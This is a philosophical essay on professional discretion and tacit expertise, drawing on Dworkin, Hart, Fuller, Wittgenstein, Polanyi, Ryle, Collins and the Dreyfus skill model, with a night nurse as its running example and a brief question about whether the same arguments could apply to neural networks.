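# Tacit expertise, reflective practice and professional discretion

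## What professional discretion is and how expertise is said to justify it

Professional discretion is the freedom that doctors, judges, social workers and similar professionals have to decide cases by their own judgment, within limits that legislatures, employers and professional bodies set through statutes, budgets, protocols and codes of conduct. These limits usually leave some room for judgment. A common argument for leaving it is that practitioners gain expertise by handling many cases, and no rulebook could hold everything they learn that way, so an organisation does better to let them use it.

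Suppose that at three in the morning a nurse on a surgical ward takes the pulse, blood pressure, temperature and breathing rate of a man who had an operation two days earlier. All four readings are within the range the ward's protocol treats as acceptable, so it prescribes waiting an hour and measuring again. But she thinks he is getting worse. If asked why, she could say that he is quieter than he was at midnight and that she doesn't like his colour, but she knows that plenty of patients are quiet and pale at that hour, and neither remark explains how sure she feels. She has worked on wards like this one for fifteen years. She rings the doctor on call, who qualified last summer.

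Whether that decision was hers to make depends partly on what kind of latitude the hospital has given her, and people use the word "discretion" for several kinds.

### Dworkin's three senses

In *The Model of Rules*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1967) distinguished three senses of "discretion". He first argued that the word applies only to people who make decisions under standards set by an authority. A man choosing a home for his family neither has discretion nor lacks it, because no authority has charged him with the choice. Dworkin compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut, an open area that exists only because restrictions surround it, and he thought one could always ask which standards a person's discretion fell under.

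Suppose a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol. The sergeant must decide what "most experienced" means, such as years of service or time under fire, and he cannot settle this by following a procedure. He has discretion in the sense that he must use judgment to apply the standard. But the standard still binds him, and if he takes his five closest friends he has disobeyed the order. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Dworkin on Hart's Model of Rules* add the example of a referee who must decide which boxer won.

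In the second sense, an official has discretion when no higher official will overturn his decision. For example, a baseball umpire rules that a runner reached second base before the ball did. The rule is plain and the umpire hardly needs to interpret it, but his ruling stands even if he is wrong.

If the sergeant is instead ordered to pick any five men, he has what Dworkin called strong discretion, because the authority has set no standard for the decision. (The other two senses of discretion are weak.) His superiors can still criticise his choice. They can call it stupid if he picks five men who have not slept for two days, or unfair if he picks the five who owe him money. These criticisms rest on general standards of good sense and fairness rather than on the order.

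### Judges, doctors and social workers

A judge plainly has discretion in the first sense. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980), a study of public employees who deal with citizens face to face, gives the example of sentencing, where judges decide which offenders receive a suspended sentence and which the maximum. Judges on a final court of appeal also have the last word, which a trial judge mostly lacks.

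Dworkin and the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart disagreed about whether judges ever have strong discretion. Hart held that every rule has a core of settled meaning and a doubtful fringe. A rule against vehicles in the park clearly excludes a lorry, but it is less clear whether it excludes a child's pedal car. Hart thought that in the fringe the law does not compel either answer, so the judge has to draw on considerations outside it and in effect makes new law. Dworkin replied that the law contains principles as well as rules. A rule, such as the requirement that a will have three witnesses, either applies or doesn't. A principle, such as the one that nobody may profit by his own wrong, can be outweighed by another principle, but a judge has a legal duty to take it into account. If Dworkin is right, a judge in a hard case has discretion only in the weak sense of having to use judgment.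 The dispute matters to the parties because a judge with strong discretion is not enforcing a right that either of them already had.

Medicine has no equivalent quarrel, but the first sense fits it closely. Wallander and Molander, in *Disentangling Professional Discretion*, break a professional decision into two steps. The practitioner first uses information about the case to reach a diagnosis, following a rule of the form "if these features occur, the situation is of this type". She then chooses a treatment, following a rule of the form "in situations of this type, do this". Either rule can be vague in its "if" part, its "then" part or both, and she has to use her judgment where it is. She needs the most judgment when a rule names some considerations but doesn't explain how to weigh them. Doctors also have considerable discretion in the second sense, at least in practice. Lipsky notes that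 professionals work relatively free from supervision by superiors or scrutiny by clients, and a colleague who reviews an operation afterwards cannot undo it. Strong discretion is presumably rarer. A doctor has something like it when a guideline lists two drugs as equally acceptable and she may prescribe either.

Social work is the messiest of the three. Its researchers have argued over whether managers and procedures have eliminated discretion from the job. David Howe held in 1991 that other people determine everything of substance in a social worker's day and leave her only the style. Evans and Harris, in *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Social Work and the (Exaggerated) Death of Discretion*, answer that this treats strong discretion as the only kind. If a person with mental health problems refuses to go into hospital, the social worker might see a refusal of necessary treatment, which points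 towards mental health law, or a complaint about the hospital and a request for help at home, which points towards community care law. Usually the social worker has to decide which statute the case falls under before either can guide anyone. British government guidance of the period also made the assessing practitioner responsible for defining the client's needs, which comes close to giving her the last word on them.

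Evans and Harris find both weak and strong discretion in this work, and they doubt that the two can be sharply separated where an agency's rules contradict one another. They also conclude that adding rules can add discretion, since someone must decide when each new rule applies. Lipsky had seen the same thing in American welfare offices, where the regulations were so long and changed so often that staff could enforce them only selectively.

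The night nurse has less latitude than any of these people. If her protocol requires nurses to ring the doctor when the readings cross a threshold "or when there is cause for concern", she has discretion in the first sense, because "cause for concern" needs judgment. If it lists only thresholds, it gives her no discretion, and her call departs from the rule. Either way, she does not have the final say, because the doctor may decline to come and the ward manager may ask her in the morning why she rang.

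### Choice, competence and autonomy

Under some definitions, discretion is little more than choice within limits. In *Social Services–Street Level Bureaucracies*, Evans quotes one that gives officials discretion whenever the limits that actually constrain them leave a choice between courses of action, including doing nothing. Under that definition, an official who decided by tossing a coin would be exercising discretion, as long as nobody could stop him.

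Hart thought this left something out. He gave a paper on discretion to a group of Harvard law professors in 1956, but it went unpublished for more than half a century. Shaw, in *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*, describes its main idea as being that discretion lies between applying a determinate rule and acting on whim, and that a person exercises it only when she decides for reasons she could defend by appeal to rational principles. Wallander and Molander take a similar view. They distinguish the space in which a practitioner may decide from the reasoning she uses there, and they hold that without a norm to guide that reasoning there would be no discretion, only fantasy. This stricter notion is the useful one for professional work, because nobody defends a nurse's latitude as a freedom to decide arbitrarily.

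Discretion also differs from competence, the capacity to judge well, which a person may have without any room to use it. A surgeon who retires keeps most of her competence but loses all her discretion. People can also have discretion without competence. Lipsky's examples include clerks in public housing offices, who influence which applicants get help despite having little or no professional training, and prison guards, who decide which looks are insolent when they write up inmates for "silent insolence". Wallander and Molander point out that when a society gives professionals room to decide, it assumes that they are capable of reasoned judgment. A particular professional may lack that capability and still have discretion until someone takes it away.

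Professional autonomy is the recognised standing to exercise discretion in one's field without seeking approval for each decision. A person can have discretion without that standing. If a ward sister tells a trainee, "Use your judgment tonight", the trainee has discretion until morning, whereas a consultant physician has it without needing anyone's permission. Writers on the professions often use the two words interchangeably. Evans and Harris attribute part of the dispute over social work to this habit, since a person who thinks of discretion as complete freedom from rules will see every new procedure as the end of it. Autonomy, as defined here, is compatible with many rules.

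People commonly distinguish a professional from a servant by asking whose judgment governs the work. A doctor decides what is good for the patient, which may differ from what the patient asked for. Someone who demands antibiotics for a cold may go home without them. A servant, on this view, carries out instructions. A valet may say that he thinks the grey suit is a mistake, but he still lays it out. Servants can be very skilled, so skill alone does not separate the two. Many people with professional training are in both positions. Lipsky says that teachers, police officers, social workers and nurses have some claim to professional status, but also a bureaucratic status that obliges them to comply with their superiors. A night nurse, for example, is responsible for her patient's good but has also agreed to follow a protocol.

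### The argument from tacit expertise

This kind of discretion has drawbacks. Critics whom Wallander and Molander cite complain that when officials in a welfare state have a lot of discretion, citizens cannot predict decisions, similar people are treated differently, and elected governments lose control over how their laws work in practice. Anyone who wants practitioners to have discretion therefore needs to justify it.

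Lipsky gives three reasons why discretion survives in front-line public work. First, the situations are often too complicated for a set format. Second, the work calls for a response to the human side of a case, as when people want a court to consider an individual offender's circumstances. Third, discretion supports workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that the worker holds the key to their well-being, a reason that would hold even if workers' judgment were no better than a checklist.

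The argument from tacit expertise depends on their judging better. In plain words it has four premises and a conclusion:

- P1. Rules do not settle every case.
- P2. Experienced practitioners settle the remaining cases by a skill that they cannot fully put into words.
- P3. In those cases their skill is more reliable than the rules, and more reliable than the judgment of overseers with less experience.
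- P4. Other people should leave a decision to whoever has the more reliable judgment about it.
- Conclusion. Employers, regulators and clients should therefore leave experienced practitioners to decide the cases that rules do not settle.

The word "tacit" comes from P2. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person shows in what she does or recognises but cannot fully state. P1 is about rules, and P2 is about how practitioners work. P3 is a comparison that one could in principle check by recording results. P4 is about who should have authority, and a person could accept the first three premises but reject P4, and so not accept the conclusion.

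The nurse's protocol uses four measurements, with a range for each, and could not list every way in which a patient can look wrong. Under the protocol, the right response to this man's numbers is to wait. According to P1, waiting is not safe for every patient with numbers like his. According to P2, fifteen years of patients have taught the nurse to recognise that someone is deteriorating before she can say what she is basing that on. According to P3, her sense of it picks out patients in trouble more accurately than the thresholds do, or than a doctor a year out of medical school would from the same bedside. According to P4, the hospital should therefore leave the decision to ring to her.

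Since she will meet patients like this again, the argument supports a standing permission, which amounts to professional autonomy in a small part of her work. She wants a doctor at the bedside, not the authority to change the man's drugs. The argument does not depend on how the night turns out, because P3 is a claim about her record over many patients, and a single good call or false alarm could not settle it.

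The same question arises for some computer programs. A neural network's behaviour comes from numerical weights adjusted on examples, not from rules that a programmer wrote. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on text to predict and produce language. Developers often train an LLM further on feedback. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) describes how people look at possible answers and mark the better one, typically with limited instructions. *AI, Judgment and Rules* (Gori, 2025), a call for papers from an ethics journal, reports a common view that judgment adds exactly what nobody can codify in rules, so machines that merely execute algorithms cannot have it. But nobody wrote down rules for the tasks that a neural network learns from examples, so anyone who defends the nurse's latitude by P1 to P4 has to say whether those premises could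 ever cover a machine.

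## Why rules need judgment, and what tacit knowledge is

P1, the premise that rules do not settle every case, can be true in two ways. Sometimes a rule gives no clear answer, as with "cause for concern" in the night nurse's protocol. Sometimes it gives a clear answer that is wrong, as a list of thresholds would if all four readings were normal while the man was bleeding internally. Philosophers and lawyers have argued that both happen, and some of their arguments support professional discretion much more strongly than others.

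### The regress of rules

The most general argument comes from Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*, Kant defined judgment as the capacity to subsume under rules, which means telling whether a particular thing falls under a given rule. He then asked whether rules could guide that capacity too.

Suppose a ward's rule is to ring the doctor when a patient gives cause for concern. The nurse must tell whether this patient does. The hospital could add a second rule, that a patient who has become unusually quiet gives cause for concern, but she must then tell whether this patient is unusually quiet. A third rule could define that as answering in fewer than three words when he had earlier answered in sentences. She would then have to decide whether a grunt is a word and whether "earlier" includes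 the evening, when his wife was visiting. Each new rule removes one doubt but contains words that she also has to apply. If applying a rule always required another rule, she could never decide whether to ring the doctor, so at some point she must see that the case fits without relying on a further rule.

Kant concluded that judgment is a talent that people can practise but nobody can teach. He gave the examples of a physician, a judge and a statesman, any of whom may know excellent rules well enough to teach them, yet still blunder when applying them.

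The argument is sound, I think most readers would agree, but it gives defenders of discretion less than they need.

The regress argument applies to every rule, including "ring if the temperature is above 38.5 degrees", though reading a thermometer takes no expertise. The regress stops wherever people can agree without effort. The argument also applies only to someone who follows a rule by understanding it. A thermostat turns the heating on at 18 degrees without judging anything, because its maker built a physical link between the temperature and the switch.

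Ludwig Wittgenstein extended the difficulty to a rule that seems to leave nothing open. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) he imagines a teacher who has trained a pupil to write out number series and has tested him up to 1000. She tells him to carry on adding 2, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When she objects, he answers that he went on in the same way. He had understood the order as roughly "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". Repeating the old examples won't help, since they fit his version as well as hers. She also can't say that she had the step from 1000 to 1002 in mind when she gave the order. She would have said "1002" if someone had asked her, but she wasn't thinking of it.

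The example leads to a paradox. If some interpretation can make any action agree with a rule, another can make it conflict, and then there is neither agreement nor conflict. Wittgenstein called this a misunderstanding, though readers who stop at the paradox take him to have shown that rules determine nothing. An interpretation only replaces one expression of a rule with another, so it cannot connect the rule to what people do. There must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and it shows in how people act. A traveller follows a signpost because someone trained him to respond to signposts and because people have a settled custom of using them. Wittgenstein accepted that, for people trained alike, the order "add 3" completely determines every step.

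Some of the agreement that people credit to a rule's wording therefore comes from shared training. Nearly everyone has been trained in arithmetic, so nobody needs an expert to learn what comes after 1000. Professional training takes longer and fewer people have had it, so a new doctor and a nurse with fifteen years' experience may both read "cause for concern" honestly but apply it differently. Adding more wording might not make them agree. But this supports the nurse's judgment only if experienced nurses largely agree with one another. If they differ among themselves as much as they differ from beginners, they have no common practice that she could have learned.

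### Open texture

Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in the park concerns doubts that arise even among people who share a language and training. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he says that general rules have an "open texture", meaning that their application becomes uncertain at some point, however smoothly they work in ordinary cases. Lawyers have canons of interpretation for such problems, but these are also general rules whose words need interpreting. An official deciding a new case can only ask whether it is sufficiently like the plain cases in the respects that matter.

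Hart didn't think that a better language would solve this. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are partly unsettled. When a council bans vehicles from a park, it decides that quiet there matters more than the convenience of motorists. Then a child arrives in an electric toy car. The council never considered whether to give up a little quiet for the pleasure of children, so officials have no earlier decision to discover, and someone must now make one. People who write a ward protocol are in the same position. They may have balanced missed emergencies against needless calls for typical patients without ever deciding whether to wake a doctor for a man whose readings are normal but who looks unwell.

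The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller made a different objection, arguing that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without knowing what it is for. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, recounts the example Fuller put to Hart in 1958, in which some patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it is hardly obvious that the rule should keep it out.

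Hart's toy car is a case where the rule's wording is unclear, and Fuller's truck is a case where the wording is clear but following it looks foolish. The night nurse's problem is closer to the truck, since a protocol made only of thresholds clearly requires her to wait. Fuller's example therefore gives her a stronger case for acting than Hart's does, but it is also riskier to rely on. Someone allowed to set aside clear words whenever their purpose seems to require it could be mistaken about the purpose, or could only pretend to serve it.

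An organisation can avoid that risk by treating a few features as decisive and applying the rule to whatever has them, regardless of the result. Hart accepted that this would bring certainty, but he thought it meant settling questions "in advance, but also in the dark". *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* argues that Hart based his case for judicial discretion mainly on policy, that is, on how officials ought to apply rules, and not on the nature of language. On that reading, a hospital could have a protocol that produces an answer for every patient, but it might regret some of those answers.

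### Practical wisdom

Aristotle had made a similar point about law in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. A law has to be general, and on some matters no general statement is correct. He compared good decisions in such cases to the soft lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to the shape of a stone. These decisions require *phronesis*, usually translated as practical wisdom, which is the ability to see what is best to do in particular circumstances. He observed that young people can be excellent at geometry but aren't practically wise, because practical wisdom takes long experience of particular cases. He also compared acting well to medicine and navigation, where the practitioner must consider what suits the occasion.

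In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) turned this into a claim about codes, using kindness as his example. A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, and McDowell describes this as something like a perceptual capacity. It can't be just a tendency to spare people's feelings, because a kind person must also be able to tell when what matters is one person's right to something, even though another will be upset. Because any consideration can turn up alongside any other, kindness draws on the whole of a person's moral sense.

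McDowell thinks it implausible that, for any reasonably adult outlook, that sense could be written down as universal principles from which a person could deduce a wise decision given the facts of a case. However carefully she drew up her code, she would meet cases in which applying it mechanically struck her as wrong. She need not have changed her mind, because the code never captured what she thought. McDowell uses Wittgenstein's example of a pupil told to add 2 to answer the suspicion that behaviour without a formula must be inconsistent. Even adding 2 does not depend on a mental mechanism that guarantees each step, so the lack of a formula for kindness is no reason to deny that kind people act consistently from case to case.

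The argument is weak because a verdict that strikes an experienced person as wrong is evidence against the code only if her reactions are reliable. A defender of codes can also accept considerations that always count but can be outweighed, much like Dworkin's principles. For example, "Causing distress counts against an act" may hold without exception. But somebody still has to weigh distress against a right, so the principle codifies the reasons for a decision but not the decision itself.

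### Could longer rules close the gap?

Longer rules cannot cover every case, because nobody can list all the exceptions. If four thresholds miss some patients, the hospital could use forty, with exceptions, and these would still be rules. As Hart put it, "A rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule." In his example, people should keep their promises, but someone who has promised to visit a friend may stay to help a person who is dangerously ill. That exception needs its own exception for when an ambulance has already come, and so on. Long codes can also be too much to enforce. Lipsky's welfare staff had so many regulations that they had to choose which to apply.

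Another remedy is to replace specific instructions with a standard. The law of negligence requires people to take reasonable care, a standard that covers every driver on every road because it leaves them to weigh the danger against the burden of avoiding it. Hart remarks that stopping, looking and listening at a junction is almost no burden unless the car is carrying a man who is bleeding to death. Legislatures sometimes hand a standard such as a "fair rate" or a "safe system" of work to a specialist body, which studies an industry and then writes detailed rules for it. This can narrow the gap a good deal, but the body has to use judgment in writing its rules, and those rules have an open texture as well.

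The objection does show that the gap varies greatly between kinds of work. Hart thought that rules succeed where one easily identified feature matters so much that other facts would rarely change anyone's mind. The prohibition on killing, with its short list of exceptions, is one such rule. Rules also succeed where their content hardly matters as long as everyone follows them, such as which side of the road to drive on. Hospitals have plenty of work of both kinds. A nurse should have no discretion, for example, over whether to check a patient's identity before a blood transfusion. P1 is true of medicine, law and social work, but it does not by itself show that rules handle any particular task badly.

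### Uncodifiable does not mean uncomputable

A machine may be able to do a task even if nobody can write down the rules for it, though people often conclude otherwise. A skill is uncodifiable if no finite set of stated rules captures it in a form that can be applied without further judgment. It is computable if some mechanical procedure gives the right output for each input. A program can build such a procedure from cases without anyone having stated how the skill works.

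Imagine that a hospital collects measurements, photographs and voice recordings from 10,000 patients at night and notes which of them deteriorated by morning. For each new patient, a program finds the 50 earlier patients whose records are most similar to the new patient's, and it sounds an alarm if more than ten of those 50 deteriorated. The program contains no description of a worrying patient, but its programmer chose how to measure similarity, which is the decision about relevant resemblance that Hart left to the official.

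A neural network leaves even that choice largely to training. It computes a function f(x, w), where x is the information about a case and w is the network's weights, often millions of them. During training, a program compares the network's output for a known case with the right answer, changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over many cases. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, points out that the finished network does not look up stored rules, and that single weights generally don't correspond to rules.

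The network is a code in one sense, since its weights are a finite list and its arithmetic is mechanical. But McDowell was talking about principles that a person could hold and reason from, and nobody could reason from a million weights about what to do for a patient. His argument rules out a handbook, but it would rule out the network only if he meant the much stronger claim that no formula of any kind could match a wise person's verdicts, and he gives little support for that.

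Anyone who trusts such a network still faces the problem of Wittgenstein's pupil, because a finite run of correct answers fits more than one rule. Budding describes a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly but might be tracking either the ears or the pupils of the eyes. Only an odd case, such as a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils, would show which. Budding also cites a real image classifier that was given no rule for recognising horses and learned the wrong one, relying on a watermark that appeared on every horse picture in its training set. It passed its tests because the test pictures came from the same collection.

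It is hard to program a computer to do a task that nobody can describe. The economist David Autor has called this obstacle "Polanyi's paradox", after Michael Polanyi, the writer who did most to explain why people cannot describe such tasks.

### Polanyi: attending from and attending to

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to philosophy in middle age, is best known for the sentence "we can know more than we can tell". He introduced it with the example of faces (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026, *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*). People can pick out a familiar face among a thousand, but they usually can't say how. The police get round this by giving a witness a kit of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines from which to assemble a likeness. The kit works only because the witness can match each drawing against a face she still can't describe.

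Polanyi's explanation rests on two kinds of awareness. A man hammering a nail feels the handle against his palm, but he attends *from* that feeling *to* the nail. Polanyi called awareness of the handle subsidiary and awareness of the nail focal. The feeling in the palm guides every blow, yet if he concentrates on it he will probably miss. A pianist who starts attending to her fingers falters in the same way.

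Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, illustrates the relation with a portrait of the American civil rights campaigner Ida B. Wells, which an artist composed from photographs of other women. A viewer sees Wells by attending from the small photographs to the whole portrait. If he examines them one at a time, he sees a series of strangers instead of Wells, and a list of the photographs wouldn't contain the portrait. While he studies one photograph, he relies on other clues, its colours and shapes, without examining them. Lowney thinks this is why attempts to spell out tacit knowledge never quite finish.

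In Polanyi's terms, the night nurse attends from clues (the man's quietness, his colour and others she can't name) to the impression that he is getting worse.

Polanyi's other famous example, in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is the bicycle. A cyclist who begins to fall to the right turns the handlebars to the right. The bicycle then follows a curve, which tends to throw him back towards the left. Polanyi asked physicists, engineers and bicycle makers about the principle and concluded that it was not generally known, even though cyclists act on it.

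In a steady turn the lean balances the curve when

tan θ = v² / (g × r)

where θ is the angle of lean from the vertical, v is the speed, r is the radius of the curve and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. Rearranged, r = v² / (g × tan θ). Take a rider moving at 5 metres per second, a gentle 18 kilometres an hour, who is leaning by 5 degrees. The tangent of 5 degrees is 0.0875, so the radius is 25 / (9.81 × 0.0875), or about 29 metres. At half that speed it is about 7 metres. Halving the speed means that the rider must turn four times as tightly to balance the same lean.

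A beginner who memorises this will still fall off. She has no instrument for measuring her lean to within a degree, and no time to use one. If her centre of gravity is a metre above the road, an uncorrected lean roughly doubles every quarter of a second, so she would fall before she finished the calculation. The formula also describes only a steady turn. It leaves out how to enter one, which involves briefly steering away from the bend so that the bicycle leans into it, and it leaves out wind, potholes and the movement of her own body. Even if she knew the right radius, she would still need to know how hard to push on the handlebars, which is part of the skill she is trying to learn.

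### Is know-how knowledge of facts?

The beginner knows a fact about cycling but can't cycle. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), held that knowing how to do something is different in kind from knowing that something is so. He rejected the idea that people act intelligently by first considering a suitable proposition and then following it.

Ryle's argument is again a regress, but it concerns acts of thinking rather than the wording of rules. Suppose a surgeon ties off a blood vessel intelligently only if she first considers an instruction about tying. She can consider instructions well or badly, since she might call to mind an irrelevant one. So to consider the instruction intelligently, she must first consider another, about which instructions to consider. That one requires a third, and so on without end, so she can never start tying. Ryle concluded that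 some acts are intelligent in their own right, because of the skill with which a person performs them.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson attacked this argument in *Knowing How* (2001). They said it needs two premises: that people use knowledge of how to do something whenever they do it, and that they contemplate a proposition whenever they use knowledge of a fact. People digest food without knowing how, so the first premise has to be limited to intentional actions. The regress then continues only if contemplating a proposition is always a further intentional action. But a woman who turns a door handle uses her knowledge that turning it opens the door, and she doesn't stop to tell herself so. If knowledge of facts can guide action without this extra step, no regress begins.

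On their account, knowing how to ride a bicycle means knowing, of some way of riding, that it is a way for oneself to ride. They add that the rider must know this under a practical mode of presentation, a mode of presentation being the guise in which a person thinks of something. For example, a man may see in a mirror that somebody's trousers are on fire without realising that they are his own. He will run for water only when he thinks of them as his. Likewise, a spectator may point at a cyclist and know that *that* is a way to ride, while the cyclist knows it in the practical guise that directs her arms and legs.

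This account has some advantages. It treats "knows how to" like "knows where to" and "knows when to", which plainly concern facts, and it allows for people who have the knowledge without the ability. A ski instructor may know how to do a stunt that she can't perform herself. But critics such as John Koethe have objected that nobody can explain what a practical mode of presentation is without mentioning know-how, which the account is supposed to explain. The objection seems strong, because only the practical mode of presentation distinguishes the cyclist from the spectator.

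P2 doesn't depend on which side is right. It requires that practitioners have a skill they cannot fully put into words. Stanley and Williamson can accept this, since telling a beginner the relevant fact does not present it to her in the practical way. If they are right, though, it is a mistake to contrast professional skill with "mere" knowledge of facts.

### Collins's three kinds and the TEA laser

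The British sociologist Harry Collins found that tacit knowledge stays tacit for different reasons in different cases, whereas Polanyi and Ryle both wrote as if the reason were much the same everywhere. In the early 1970s Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy the transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had built one and published the design, so on the usual view of science any competent physicist could have built another from the published design.

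Collins interviewed the scientists and found that none of them had built a working laser from written sources alone. The successful ones had all talked to, visited or exchanged staff with a laboratory that already had one. Advice from a go-between who had not built the laser himself was never enough, and some groups failed even with good contacts. The leads between the capacitors and the electrodes, for example, had to be short, but a circuit diagram shows only what the leads connect, not their length. A visitor who copied the layout of a working machine would get short leads even if nobody had told him they mattered.

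The study covers only a small number of laboratories, and it rests on what scientists told Collins about their successes and failures. It shows that the papers of the time were not enough to build the laser, but it doesn't rule out that a fuller paper could have been enough. Physicists could write down what they knew about the leads once they understood it.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) Collins named this kind of case and two others. *Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but haven't, because of their relations with one another. They may be keeping a secret, assume that the listener already knows, or not realise that a detail matters. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is tacit because of the limits of human bodies and brains. Collins thought that balancing on a bicycle belongs here, because on an asteroid with hardly any gravity the bicycle would topple so slowly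 that a rider could work out each correction from the formula. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living there. Riding in traffic requires some, because a cyclist has to judge what a driver's glance means, and that differs between cities. In a martial arts example that Lowney repeats from Collins, a fighter could win by hitting his opponent on the head with a baseball bat, but that wouldn't count as a right move, because the community decides what counts.

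Collins held that relational and somatic knowledge can in principle be made explicit, and that only collective knowledge resists this. The same view underlies his doubts about LLMs. He counts a skill as explicit once a machine can perform it, since engineers can take the machine apart and say how it works. Lowney disagrees, because a neural network may perform a bodily skill while its inner layers remain too tangled for anyone to say what each part contributes. Lowney seems to be right, at least for networks trained on examples.

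### Which professional knowledge is merely unstated?

Much of what professionals know but don't state is relational. A solicitor knows that a certain judge stops reading after ten pages. A ward nurse knows which surgeon wants a call about a slight fever and which one will be annoyed. They could easily write these things down, but they don't, mainly out of politeness.

Other knowledge stays unstated because the person who has it hasn't sorted it out. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter reported in 1993 on nurses in neonatal intensive care who noticed infections in premature babies before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't at first say how they did it. When interviewers took them through particular incidents in detail, they listed signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Chuma and colleagues call such knowledge contingently tacit, meaning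 that people can state it when asked the right question. They contrast it with knowledge that is destroyed when someone tries to state it, as with the pianist's fingers. Their paper promotes a computer memory sold by two of its authors' company, but the distinction is useful without the product.

An anaesthetist's feel for a needle is much harder to convey. As she pushes it towards the space around the spinal cord, she waits for the sudden loss of resistance that shows it has arrived. Textbooks describe this, and an engineer could measure the force in newtons, but neither gives a trainee the feel for it. The knowledge is somatic, meaning that people can state it, but not in a form that another person can use without practice. A surgeon's sense of how much tension to keep on a suture is similar.

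Collective knowledge is the best candidate for knowledge that nobody can put into words, or that changes so much that any description would soon be out of date. A social worker hears a tired mother joke that she'll leave the children at the bus station, and has to judge whether it is only a joke. The social worker could give a newcomer some guidance, such as to consider the mother's tone or what she said last week. But to use it, the newcomer would need to know how people in that town joke, which changes over time. A judge who decides what a reasonable employer would have done relies on the same sort of background knowledge.

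The night nurse has several kinds of knowledge. Her remark that the man is quieter than he was at midnight can go into a protocol. In 2017 the Royal College of Physicians added new confusion to the early warning score that British hospitals use. Earlier versions had not scored this change in a patient's manner separately. Her sense of his colour might go into a protocol too if someone found a way to measure it. It may not be possible to write down how she puts these signs together, or what she understands from this particular man's silence, given how he talked yesterday. P2 is true of those parts of her knowledge. Where her knowledge is merely unstated, the hospital can either leave the decision to her or ask her what she knows and share it with every nurse on the ward.

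## The Dreyfus model: from following rules to expert intuition

P2, the premise that experienced practitioners work by a skill they cannot fully state, does not explain how they acquire that skill. The best-known answer comes from the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an applied mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley. They argued that learners begin by following rules, improve by gradually giving them up, and end with expert intuition. This intuition is an immediate recognition of what a situation calls for, and it comes from long experience of similar situations. Their account reverses a view they attributed to the psychologist Jean Piaget, that people become more proficient as they move from concrete cases to abstract principles.

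### The 1980 report

Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980) set out the model in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, research funded by the US Air Force. Their examples come from flying, chess and learning a foreign language, but the same stages can also describe the night nurse's career.

She started as a *novice*, a student on her first ward. Her teacher broke the work down into features she could recognise without experience of patients, such as breathing rate, and gave her rules for acting on them. If a patient took more than 24 breaths a minute, she told the nurse in charge, whether he had heart failure or had just climbed the stairs.

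After some time with real patients she reached *competence*. She could now recognise patterns such as laboured breathing, which the brothers called "aspects". They thought that a teacher can convey an aspect only by pointing out good examples, since no list of features defines it. Pilots learn the same way to tell when an aircraft is about to stall. Once she could recognise aspects, her teacher could give her guidelines that mentioned them, such as "sit him up if his breathing is laboured". But she treated all aspects as equally important, so a poor appetite worried her as much as a swollen calf, which can be a sign of a blood clot.

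At *proficiency* she saw whole situations in the light of a goal, which made some aspects stand out. When she was watching a man for complications after surgery, his calf mattered much more than his appetite. His appetite became more important when she was getting him ready to go home. A pilot intent on landing ignores the ground beyond the far end of the runway until he thinks he may have to abandon the landing and climb away. She still used a memorised principle to decide what to do about what she saw.

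With *expertise* she no longer needed the principle. She had met so many situations that an appropriate response normally came to her with each new one, and she found herself walking to the telephone. Expert pilots told the brothers that they no longer felt they were flying an aeroplane, only that they were flying. In *mastery*, the last stage, an expert gains no further mental capacity but has moments when she is so absorbed that she stops monitoring herself and performs even better than usual.

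The report derives these stages from four mental functions. Recollection concerns whether the learner draws on experience of similar situations. Recognition concerns whether she sees a situation as separate parts or as a whole. Decision concerns how she arrives at an action, and awareness concerns whether part of her mind monitors her performance.

| Function | Novice | Competence | Proficiency | Expertise | Mastery |
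|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recollection | Non-situational | Situational | Situational | Situational | Situational |
| Recognition | Decomposed | Decomposed | Holistic | Holistic | Holistic |
| Decision | Analytical | Analytical | Analytical | Intuitive | Intuitive |
| Awareness | Monitoring | Monitoring | Monitoring | Monitoring | Absorbed |

Each function changes once, and the brothers claimed that the changes always come in this order. Four functions with two forms each could combine in 16 ways, but the fixed order allows only five. The brothers were therefore claiming much more than that people improve with practice. Their model rules out, for example, a beginner who becomes absorbed in what she is doing, although plenty of amateur pianists seem to do so. The report contains no measurements that would test the order.

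### Why responsibility enters at competence

The brothers changed their list of stages in *Mind over Machine* (1986), a book for general readers, and Stuart Dreyfus (2004) summarises the new list in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*. In the new list, a nurse who has just learned to recognise laboured breathing is an *advanced beginner*. Competence comes next, with a new meaning, and expertise is the last stage.

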